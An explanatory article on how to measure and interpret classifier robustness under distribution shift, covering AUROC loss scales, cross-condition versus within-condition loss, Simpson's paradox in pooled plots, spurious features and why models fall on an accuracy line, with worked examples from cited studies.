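Even without noise, the choice of measure can determine whether better models seem more robust. Suppose a shift raises the standard deviation of every model's scores within each class by 43% but leaves the class averages unchanged. Every model then loses 30% of its separation d′. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), which gives the following results.

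| Baseline AUROC | Shifted AUROC | Difference (points) | Ratio, shifted to baseline | Above-chance AUROC kept | Probit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 0.91 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 8.5 | 0.91 | 79% | 0.38 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 5.5 | 0.94 | 88% | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.985 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 97% | 0.93 |

The loss in points rises until the baseline reaches about 0.88 and then shrinks. A researcher would therefore find that better models lose more if the baselines ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, but less if they ranged from 0.90 to 0.999. The ratio falls and then rises, so the result again depends on the range of baselines. The share of above-chance AUROC, (shifted − 0.5)/(baseline − 0.5), increases throughout and makes the best model look the most robust. The probit difference also increases throughout, but because it measures loss,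 it makes the best model look the least robust.

None of these measures is wrong. A loss of one point means the model puts one more pair in a hundred in the wrong order, which may be what a user cares about. But the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 40% to 43% for the weakest model and fifteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.5%, for the strongest. If the shift instead lowered every model's d′ by the same amount, the probit difference would be the same for all of them.

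A model that starts with an AUROC of 0.52 can lose only 0.02 before it reaches chance at 0.5, although it can fall further if the shift reverses its ranking. Researchers may therefore leave out a small model with a low starting AUROC. Near the top of the scale, measures of variation shrink automatically. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also measured robustness by the standard deviation of scores across versions of a question. If a model's answers were independent, this would be about 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.2 at 96%, even though the model had no special resistance to rewording.

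Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, report both points and shares for detectors that look for missing or wrongly combined parts in product photographs. They tested the detectors on images that were partly darkened or zoomed out. Three of the detectors show how much the measure matters:

| Detector | Baseline AUROC | Shifted AUROC | Loss in points | Above-chance AUROC lost |
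|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyCLIP | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 | 41.1% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% | 9.7 | 38.2% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% | 15.3 | 39.0% |

LogSAD lost five times as many AUROC points as AnomalyCLIP, but all three lost about the same share of their above-chance AUROC, so their baselines account for most of the difference in points. Baselines don't explain every loss in the experiment, though. Two detectors with baselines above 96% lost 62% and 74% of their above-chance AUROC, while one of Efe and Temizel's own classifiers, with a baseline of 93.2%, lost only 1.6%.

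The direction of a correlation can also depend on how robustness is measured. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and sound. Models with higher accuracy on clean data were also more accurate on imperfect data but, after adjustment for initial accuracy, their accuracy tended to fall faster.

### Lost ranking and moving scores

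A fall in AUROC can also combine two failures. The model may become worse at telling positives from negatives under the new conditions, or it may still rank cases well within each condition but give higher scores to everything in one condition than in another. The second failure lowers AUROC only when the test set mixes conditions, as happened with Movahhedrad and colleagues' constructed score on a mix of two groups.

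Efe and Temizel separate within-condition loss from cross-condition loss. They tested images under seven conditions: unaltered, with brightness reduced by 20%, 40% or 60%, and zoomed out by 5%, 10% or 15%. In the mixed test, they assigned each image one of these conditions at random and calculated a single AUROC for the whole set, averaged over 100 random assignments. They also tested each altered condition separately and averaged the six AUROCs. The fall from the clean AUROC to this average is the within-condition loss, and the further fall to the mixed AUROC is the cross-condition loss.

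| Detector | Clean | Average within conditions | Mixed | Within-condition loss | Cross-condition loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 7.1 | 2.6 |

CSAD and SALAD had similar baselines and similar total losses, 29.6 and 34.1 points, but for different reasons. CSAD's loss came mostly from becoming worse at recognising faulty products in altered images, while SALAD's came mostly from giving altered images higher scores, whether or not the product was faulty. All four detectors compare a photograph with normal ones taken under one lighting setup and from one camera position, so they may treat darkness as a fault.

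The two losses need different remedies. A factory that knows the lighting of each photograph can set a separate threshold for each condition, which could remove SALAD's cross-condition loss. The same remedy would leave CSAD at 75.0%, because adjusting all the scores in a condition together doesn't change their order. Of the four detectors, SALAD has the lowest AUROC on the mixed images and the highest within conditions. (Part of this advantage comes from the test, since one of SALAD's inputs still came from the unaltered images.)

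The split is approximate because the mixed set includes unaltered images, which the average within conditions leaves out. Including them would move about 3 points of CSAD's loss and 1.5 points of SALAD's from within to across conditions, but the same part would still be larger for each detector.

When a researcher tests a model separately at two hospitals, AUROC measures only the loss within each hospital. Pooling the patients adds the loss from ranking patients at one hospital against patients at the other, so two studies of the same model can report different losses.

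### A fair test

A fair test of whether the baseline predicts the loss has to specify the scale, ideally before anyone sees the results, and what "no relation" would mean on that scale. Equal losses in points, equal percentage losses and equal losses of d′ are different hypotheses. If the models have different baselines, at most one of these can be true unless nothing is lost.

The baseline AUROC on the horizontal axis should also be independent of the one used to calculate the loss. The simplest way to do this is to split the original test cases randomly in half, keeping cases from the same patient or source together. The AUROC on one half goes on the horizontal axis, and the loss is the AUROC on the other half minus the shifted AUROC. If the first half's AUROC is high by chance, that can't create an apparent loss. Chiolero and colleagues warn that repeated medical measurements taken close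 together may share errors, but separate test cases largely avoid this. Researchers who select the best models need to do so on a third set of cases.

Noise on the horizontal axis still flattens the fitted line. If e is the share of the variance in baseline AUROC that comes from measurement error, dividing the slope from the split-half method by 1 − e corrects for this. Without a split, a method by the statistician N. Blomqvist, which performed best with two measurements in Chiolero and colleagues' simulations, corrects the slope b of loss on baseline to

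(b − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose the baselines have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each has an independent standard error of 0.015. Then e, the share of the baselines' variance due to measurement error, is 0.09. Correcting for this error shrinks an observed slope of 0.10, or one extra point of loss for every ten points of baseline, to about 0.01. An inaccurate value of e would distort this result, but test-set size and resampling usually give a good estimate.

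*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) separates the two baselines more completely. It tests ImageNet classifiers on images that combine objects with backgrounds, and measures how much accuracy falls from random combinations to an especially hard one. MobileNetV3-Small, with an ImageNet accuracy of 67.6%, falls from 33.1% to 23.2%, a loss of 9.9 points. ImageNet accuracy isn't used to calculate this loss, so a correlation between the two wouldn't come from a shared number. The study also compares the loss with the losses from random combinations, which shows how large a drop can arise without searching for a hard one.

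Confidence intervals for the difference between two models' losses should account for the models being tested on the same cases. Suppose each model has a standard error of 0.02 on both the original and the new data, and the models' errors on the same cases have a correlation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about ±3.5 points. Treating the errors as independent would give ±7.8 points, which is too wide to detect a real difference of five points. To estimate the interval, a researcher can draw test cases at random with replacement, use the same draw for every model, recalculate the losses and repeat this 1,000 times. If the new data are altered copies of the original cases, each copy should stay with its original in the draw.

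Hope and colleagues recommend publishing the correlation between the two scores and the ratio of their spreads alongside the correlation with change. Researchers can also apply Goldsmith and colleagues' comparison of recovery rules to classifiers. They can fit a constant loss in points, a constant loss of d′ and a proportional loss of d′ to some of the models, then check which rule best predicts the shifted AUROC of the others. The held-out models should come from different families, because almost any rule could easily predict a near copy of a fitted model.

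## What each point in the scatter stands for

Even a fair measure of loss can give a misleading correlation if the plot mixes different kinds of points. Most of the plots discussed so far have one point per model, with every model tested on the same original and new data. Others have one point per checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) or one per topic, as in Haller and colleagues' plot of MMLU subjects. Each kind of plot helps with a different decision.

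| Each point is | A trend across the points helps to decide |
|---|---|
| A model, with the data fixed | Which model to use on that kind of new data |
| A checkpoint from one training run | When to stop training |
| A dataset or topic, with the model fixed | Where to trust the model |
| A model-dataset pair | Neither which model to use nor where to trust it, until someone separates the models from the datasets |

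### Two opposite trends in nine points

Suppose a researcher tests three models on each of three datasets, and every dataset has an original and a shifted version.

| Dataset | Baseline AUROCs | Losses | Shifted AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.81 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.62, 0.61 |

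Across all nine points, baseline and loss have a correlation of −0.90, so a higher baseline goes with a smaller loss. But within every dataset the correlation is +1, and each extra point of baseline AUROC goes with half a point more loss. The pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between the datasets. Dataset 3 may be harder, which would lower every model's baseline and also make the shift more damaging.

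Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox: a trend that holds in every group changes direction in the combined data. The ecological fallacy is the related mistake of inferring the trend within groups from the group averages alone. The averages here are a baseline of 0.93 with a loss of 0.03, 0.83 with 0.07, and 0.73 with 0.11, so the loss falls in a straight line as the baseline rises. This shows only that models lose less on datasets where they start higher, not that a better model loses less.

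Both trends are real and can be useful. Someone with one model and several possible uses for it could reasonably expect smaller losses on data like dataset 1. Someone choosing a model for dataset 1 should expect the one with the highest baseline AUROC to lose the most, although it still ranks first after the shift.

The simplest way to remove the differences between datasets is to subtract each dataset's average baseline from its baselines and its average loss from its losses. In the example, every dataset then gives the same three points: (0.02, 0.01), (0, 0) and (−0.02, −0.01). The correlation across these adjusted points is the within-dataset correlation, which is +1 here.

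Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a strong relation between accuracy and consistency in pooled data, so their result would need this adjustment before it could describe models on a single dataset. Teney and colleagues criticise a separate problem, biased sampling, which concerns the models a researcher leaves out.

### What would make a relation general

A within-dataset correlation still averages over the datasets and could hide a rising trend in one and a falling trend in another. A fuller model gives each dataset its own line:

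lossᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ × (baselineᵢⱼ − average baselineⱼ) + errorᵢⱼ,

where i is the model and j the dataset. The intercept aⱼ is the average loss on dataset j, and the slope bⱼ is the extra loss that goes with a higher baseline there.

The relation is general if the slopes bⱼ are similar across many datasets. A high pooled correlation is poor evidence of this because it hardly depends on the slopes. Reversing the losses on dataset 3, so that the best model lost 0.10 and the worst 0.12, would change the slope there from +0.5 to −0.5 but move the pooled correlation only from −0.90 to −0.94.

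A multilevel model treats each dataset's slope as a draw from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation τ. Suppose b is 0.3. If τ is 0.05, about 95% of datasets have slopes between 0.2 and 0.4, and a user can expect a similar slope on the next dataset. If τ is 0.4, the range is about −0.5 to 1.1, and the user can't reliably predict whether better models will lose more or less. Estimating τ takes many datasets. Testing a thousand more models on the same three datasets would make each slope estimate more precise but would barely help predict the slope on a fourth.

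By this standard, the probit slopes of 0.76 to 0.95 that Baek and colleagues found on six shifts are encouraging. But a line fitted the points closely on those six shifts. On others, such as Camelyon17, the points hardly follow a line, so there is little basis for comparing slopes.

### Groups hidden inside one test set

Pooling can also hide opposite trends within a single test set. Suppose a better model is 2 points less accurate than a weaker one on 70% of the new images and 18 points more accurate on the other 30%. Its overall accuracy is then 4 points higher (0.3 × 18 − 0.7 × 2), even though it is less accurate on the larger group.

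Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models classified each new example correctly. OODSelect then gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

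correlation(baseline accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of weights)².

The first term steers the selection toward examples on which better models do worse, and the second keeps the size of the subset close to a chosen number S. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also gives the rank correlation, which a few extreme models can't dominate.

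| New data | Correlation, all examples | Share in subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17), hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17), hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
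| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset covers more than half of the new data. A slightly smaller subset, with 50,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, has a correlation of −0.83. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but at hospital 5 and on the sketches the two correlations have opposite signs. A few unusual models probably produced the negative correlations there.

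The subsets are not just difficult examples. On the examples that the most models got wrong, the correlation was usually close to zero, because good and bad models failed alike. Selecting the images least like the training data did not produce the same reversals either. The chest X-ray result held, though more weakly, when the models used to select the subsets and the models tested on them came from different architecture families.

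A stronger reservation is that the method chooses examples based on the outcome. Tests on other models show that the reversal isn't specific to the models used in the selection, but these tests use the same images. New patients at the same hospital might not divide in the same way. It is also hard to say who the affected patients are. In one subset, 68% of the X-rays had a label for miscellaneous pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole set, and that difference is too small to identify the subset.

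The correlations also don't show how much accuracy the better models lose. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes one of the researchers warning that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data, but the figures in the table don't establish that. A correlation of −0.3 means that baseline accuracy explains about 9% of the variation between models, so the best model could easily rank in the middle. Salaudeen and colleagues measured accuracy, and AUROC within the subsets might not fall in the same way.

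For someone choosing a model, baseline AUROC is still a good guide to average accuracy on these datasets, but it is less reliable for a particular group of patients. Measuring accuracy for that group requires labelled cases from it.

### Checkpoints from one training run

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of image classifiers after every pass through the training data. They took networks already trained on one large image collection and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Partway through fine-tuning, these networks rose above the line that fits finished models, which means they had positive effective robustness. By the end, they had returned to the line on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Networks that started from random weights stayed near the line throughout.

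The accuracy of the pretrained networks rose on both the original and the new data even as their effective robustness disappeared. Andreassen and colleagues' line for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set makes it possible to see how:

logit(new accuracy) = 0.832 × logit(original accuracy) − 0.474.

At 90% original accuracy, the line gives 79.5% on the new images. A hypothetical checkpoint with 90% original accuracy that reached 82% on the new images would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points. If the same network finished training at 97% on the original images and fell exactly on the line, it would score 91.8% on the new ones. Its effective robustness would drop to zero, even though its accuracy on the new images rose by 9.8 points and its loss shrank from 8 points to 5.2. The network would therefore appear to get worse with training on a plot of effective robustness against baseline, but better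 on a plot of loss.

Stopping early would therefore have been a mistake here. But Teney and colleagues' waterbirds results show that the checkpoint with the best baseline isn't always the best on new data, and a plot of finished models can't show which checkpoint is.

The checkpoints above the line also seem to find different images difficult. The standard ImageNet models in the comparison all misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but one pretrained network at the peak of its effective robustness got about a tenth of these right. This doesn't fit Recht and colleagues' simple model, in which all classifiers share one scale of difficulty. Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve effective robustness to the end of training, for example by mixing in pretraining images, but none of their methods worked. Some of it remained anyway on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, which consists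 of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a checkpoint that lies above the line for one kind of new data also does so for others. They used seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families. They fine-tuned each model on the sentence-implication task that McCoy and colleagues used, with at most 128 examples from either MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI. At many checkpoints, they measured accuracy on the original task and on seven other datasets.

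Scores on two new datasets can rise together just because both follow the baseline. Boglioni and colleagues remove this shared influence in three steps:

1. Fit a curve that predicts accuracy on each new dataset from baseline accuracy.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint.
3. Correlate what is left for one new dataset with what is left for another.

The result is a partial correlation. With straight lines instead of curves, it equals

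(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

where r₁₂ is the ordinary correlation between the two new scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the baseline. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.8 and r₁₂ is 0.64, the partial correlation is zero, and the baseline accounts for the whole relation. If r₁₂ is 0.5, the partial correlation is −0.39. Checkpoints that do better than expected on one new dataset then tend to do worse than expected on the other, although the two scores rise together.

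Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models didn't show stronger correlations. Finished models with similar baselines can also do well on different datasets. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models had baselines of 89.0% and 87.4%. OPT did far better on SciTail, which uses science exam questions (74.7% against 53.7%), while OLMo2 did far better on PAWS, which uses sentences with scrambled words (66.9% against 48.6%).

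Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. With 128 training examples, the OPT models averaged between 46% and 53% on PAWS and another difficult dataset, where guessing gives 50%. Differences between checkpoints this close to 50% may be random, and random differences don't correlate consistently. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred separately trained models. Even so, one good result on new data is weak evidence that a model is robust in general.

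### Reading a published scatter plot

*ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 models that screen for autism from ten yes-or-no questionnaire answers. It reports a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in all three age groups. Each point in its plots is a model, and each age group has its own plot, which avoids the pooling problem.

The baseline is F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Robustness is 1 minus the average loss of accuracy under three kinds of change: flipping 10% to 30% of the answers, adding random noise to them, and setting the one to three most important answers to zero. Singh and colleagues give full robustness figures for nine of the models.

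| Model | Adults: F1, robustness | Children: F1, robustness | Adolescents: F1, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.961, 0.933 | 0.901, 0.893 | 0.797, 0.948 |
| TabNet | 0.940, 0.924 | 0.864, 0.951 | 0.768, 0.980 |
| Random forest | 0.961, 0.915 | 0.908, 0.887 | 0.803, 0.940 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.961, 0.922 | 0.909, 0.900 | 0.808, 0.955 |
| AdaBoost | 1.000, 0.920 | 0.867, 0.954 | 0.761, 0.940 |
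| XGBoost, tuned | 1.000, 0.837 | 0.912, 0.815 | 0.795, 0.924 |
| TabTransformer, tuned | 1.000, 0.840 | 0.915, 0.771 | 0.750, 0.916 |
| FT-Transformer, tuned | 1.000, 0.840 | 0.907, 0.805 | 0.772, 0.847 |
| TabPFN | 1.000, 0.833 | 0.911, 0.763 | 0.837, 0.815 |

The correlation between F1 and robustness is −0.78 for adults, −0.79 for children and −0.37 for adolescents. These figures may exaggerate the trend, because most of the models missing from the table are in the middle of the range.

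Singh and colleagues divide each plot into quadrants at an F1 of 0.95 and a robustness of 0.90. A model in the top right quadrant is both accurate and robust. No model reaches an F1 of 0.95 for children or adolescents, so that quadrant is empty in both plots whether or not there is a trade-off. For adults, the quadrant contains four of the nine models, including AdaBoost with a perfect F1. If the lines were at the medians, the tuned random forest would be in the top right quadrant for children. Quadrants help identify models that meet a requirement, but whether one is empty depends on where the lines are.

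The adolescent trend depends on one outlier. TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables, has the highest F1 and the lowest robustness. Without it, the correlation changes from −0.37 to +0.24. The trend is therefore weak evidence about models in general, though TabPFN's fragility still matters to anyone thinking of using it.

With noise added, five of the nine models change by no more than about one point in any age group, while the other four lose between 12 and 38 points. Among adults, TabPFN loses 26.4 points, which is equivalent to 39 of the 148 people in the test set. That is about the number of positive cases, so the model may have labelled everyone negative. One possible cause is how a model handles values between 0 and 1. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 still treats a noisy 0.9 as a yes, while software that rounds down treats it as a no. This would be a weakness, but it has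 little to do with how accurate the model is.

Excluding the noise removes the adult trade-off. If the three kinds of change count equally in the robustness score, flipped and deleted answers lower the scores of the five models with a perfect F1 by about 12 points each, and those of the four imperfect models by 10 to 13.

The adult baselines are also too close together to support a trend. Singh and colleagues write that 148 adult records remained after they removed duplicates, but they also list 736 adults and test on a fifth of the data, so 148 is almost certainly the size of the test set. An F1 of 0.961 then means three mistakes, and TabNet's 0.940 means five. The 95% uncertainty bar for the error rate runs from 0% to 2.5% for a model with no mistakes, and from about 0.4% to 5.8% for one with three. Models tested on the same people can differ even if their bars overlap, but a paired test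 of those two models, which counts only the people on whom they disagree, gives p = 0.25. AUROC separates the models even less, since all nine score at least 0.997 on adults.

The perfect scores arise because *ASD-Bench* takes its labels from the questionnaire, and a model given the answers can reconstruct the rule that produced the label, as *Label leakage unmasked* points out. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* calls both of the autism questionnaire benchmarks it examined "label-tautological". Models that have all recovered the same rule should lose about the same accuracy when answers change, as the five perfect models do. Flipping an answer can also change the rule's result. If the cut-off is six, someone with six positive answers becomes negative when one of them is flipped, and the benchmark then marks a model wrong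 for applying the rule correctly.

The children's results are the best evidence for a trade-off. The test set has about 500 children, no model is perfect, and the correlation is still −0.68 with AUROC as the baseline. F1 also correlates with the loss from flipped and deleted answers alone (0.84), but this comes from the two weakest models, TabNet and AdaBoost, which lose about 7 points each. The other seven lose between 11 and 18 points, and among them the correlation is 0.03.

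## What changed between the original and the new data

Models with higher baselines also did better on the new images in the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, but on Waterbirds they often did worse than models with lower baselines. One simple kind of classifier can produce both patterns, depending on how the models differ and how the shift affects the features they use.

### A score built from two features

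Suppose a classifier looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and adds up two features of each image. The outline of the lung is a stable feature, because it indicates a collapse in any hospital. A chest tube is a spurious feature, because doctors insert it after they have diagnosed the collapse. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a real classifier that picked up this cue. The score is

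stable feature + w × spurious feature,

where w is the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. Let both features be independent and normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1. If the class averages are a apart on the stable feature and b apart on the spurious one, they are a + wb apart on the score, which has a standard deviation of √(1 + w²). The separation is therefore

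d′ = (a + wb) / √(1 + w²),

and AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). Now let the shift reverse the spurious feature, so that b becomes −b. With b = 1, five models give these results.

| Stable separation a | Reliance w | Baseline AUROC | Shifted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The models with a = 1 differ only in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Among them, a higher baseline AUROC goes with a lower shifted AUROC. The models with w = 0.5 differ only in how well they use the stable feature. Under the same shift, their baseline and shifted AUROCs rise together, and their loss shrinks from about 20 points to about 11.

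If models differ in both respects, the baseline AUROC may not predict the loss under shift. For example, a model with a = 1.41 that ignores the spurious feature and the model with a = 1 and w = 1 both have a baseline AUROC of 0.84, but after the shift the first stays at 0.84 and the second drops to chance.

Most shifts probably weaken a spurious feature without reversing it. Suppose the feature's separation changes from b to b′. The value of w that gives the highest AUROC then changes from b/a on the baseline data to b′/a on the shifted data. The next table shows the shifted AUROC when a = b = 1.

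| Spurious separation after the shift, b′ | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0 (useless) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

When b′ is 0.5, some reliance on the spurious feature helps on both datasets, and further reliance helps only on the original data. A plot of these models would rise and then fall, like the curves Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17.

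A shift can also damage both features equally, for example by adding the same amount of noise to each. Every model's d′ then shrinks by the same factor, whatever its w. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) makes this distinction for detectors of fake speech. A change in recording conditions degrades almost any detector, while losing a shortcut is a "selective failure" that affects the detectors that rely on it.

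### Why so many models fall on a line

Older theory gives an upper bound on how much accuracy a model can lose, based on how far apart the two data distributions are. That bound doesn't show whether better models lose more or less. Miller and colleagues therefore propose a simple model of the data that predicts a linear relationship between accuracy on the two distributions.

In their model, each case has d features, and the two classes have averages μ and −μ. Every feature has the same standard deviation σ within a class. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and then moves the class averages a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 has a baseline accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). On the new data, its accuracy on the probit scale is

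(α/γ) × baseline accuracy on the probit scale + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero. All linear classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from that line is at most

(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

For β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.14 with 100 features and 0.004 with 100,000. If α is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 75% falls to 68.2%. The slope is the same for AUROC, because in this model the probit of AUROC is always √2 times the probit of accuracy.

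The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. Reversing a spurious feature violates this assumption because the change lies exactly along a feature that some models use more than others, and an attacker violates it on purpose. Pretraining can violate it in the model's favour if the pretraining data already contain something like the shift.

The noise must also affect all directions in proportion to their original variance. Suppose one feature has class averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1, and another has averages 0.2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier using either feature alone has an AUROC of 0.92. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.03 to both features raises the first feature's variance from 1 to 1.03, and its AUROC stays at 0.92. The second feature's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.04, which halves the separation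 between its classes, measured in standard deviations, and lowers its AUROC to 0.76. The two classifiers have equal baselines but different losses, even though the noise did not reverse the order of the class averages on either feature.

This is why Miller and colleagues compared two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. The models fell much closer to a line when the noise had the same correlations as the images. The theory is less helpful for predicting which real shifts will produce a line. For instance, covariance may be one reason the CIFAR-10 models stay on a line under fog and not under independent pixel noise, but the theory doesn't explain the difference any further.

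### Models that make the same mistakes

A line can also arise without normal distributions. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) suggests treating a test set as a mixture of easy and hard images. Suppose a model's accuracy is a on easy images and 2a − 1 on hard ones, and that hard images make up 10% of the original test set and 50% of the new one. A model with a = 0.95 then falls from 94.5% on the original set to 92.5% on the new one, and a model with a = 0.85 falls from 83.5% to 77.5%. Plotting new accuracy against original accuracy for all such models gives a line with a slope of 1.36.

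This works only if all the models find the same images hard. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) tested a version of this condition by measuring, for each pair among 66 ImageNet models, how often the less accurate model was right where the more accurate one was wrong. This happened on less than 9% of the images for every pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of the pairs. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made their mistakes independently, it would happen on 18% of the images.

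An example with three models shows why this produces a line. Their accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, and each model gets everything right that a weaker one does. The 70% model's lead over the 60% model then comes from one group of images that makes up 10% of the test set, and the 80% model's lead over the 70% model comes from another 10%. A shift can make these groups more or less common. Mania and Sra found that between ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, the share of such groups fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, give or take less than a percentage point. A lead of 10 points would therefore stay between about 5 and 15 points, so the order of the models couldn't change. The 70% model would also end up within 5.5 points of the line through the other two.

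Mania and Sra show with examples that similar mistakes and a small shift are both necessary for this guarantee. If the three models make independent mistakes, a shift of the same size can move them to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which makes the 70% model worse than the 60% model. If the models make nested mistakes but the shift is large, they can end at 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the 70% model 20 points off the line.

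The explanation fits ImageNet better than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, some groups of images became up to 2.7 times as common in the rebuilt test set, which is too large a change for the bound to be useful, yet the points still lie very close to the line. Mania and Sra also don't explain why models make the same mistakes. One possible reason, based on the two-feature example, is that models with the same w tend to fail on the same images, those where the spurious feature outweighs the stable one. If nearly all ImageNet models learn similar shortcuts from the same photographs, their ranking would stay the same even when those shortcuts stop working.

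### Benchmarks that leave the shortcuts intact

Researchers use many shifted datasets to test whether a method avoids spurious features. On these benchmarks, ordinary training often gives the highest accuracy on the new data, and models with higher baseline accuracy usually do better there too. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift leaves the spurious features as useful as before, because a model then loses no accuracy by depending on them.

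They derive conditions under which a shift does expose the reliance. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an abstract on the same question, one condition is that the shift must reverse the spurious correlation or sufficiently reduce its signal relative to noise. In the two-feature example, this means that b′ is negative or small. X-rays of patients not yet treated would meet this condition, because none would show a chest tube and b′ would be 0. X-rays from another hospital where doctors insert tubes just as often would not meet it, however different the scanners were.

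Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of shifted data, and found that most showed it. They recommend that researchers prefer datasets without it and look for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

The audit weakens the evidence that better models hold up better under distribution shift. Tight lines on ten datasets don't show that better models withstand changes in spurious features if none of the shifts changed those features. A line fitted to a whole test set can also hide a subset with a downward trend, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found in chest X-rays.

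But a line does not reliably show that the shortcuts still work. In the two-feature example, among models with w = 0.5, those that do better on the original data also do better on the new data, even though the shift has reversed the spurious feature. Each model's d′ falls by 0.89, so on the probit scale the models lie on a straight line below the diagonal. Performance on the new data falls as original performance rises only if the tested models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature. If they all learned the same shortcut, a harsh benchmark could therefore look misspecified.

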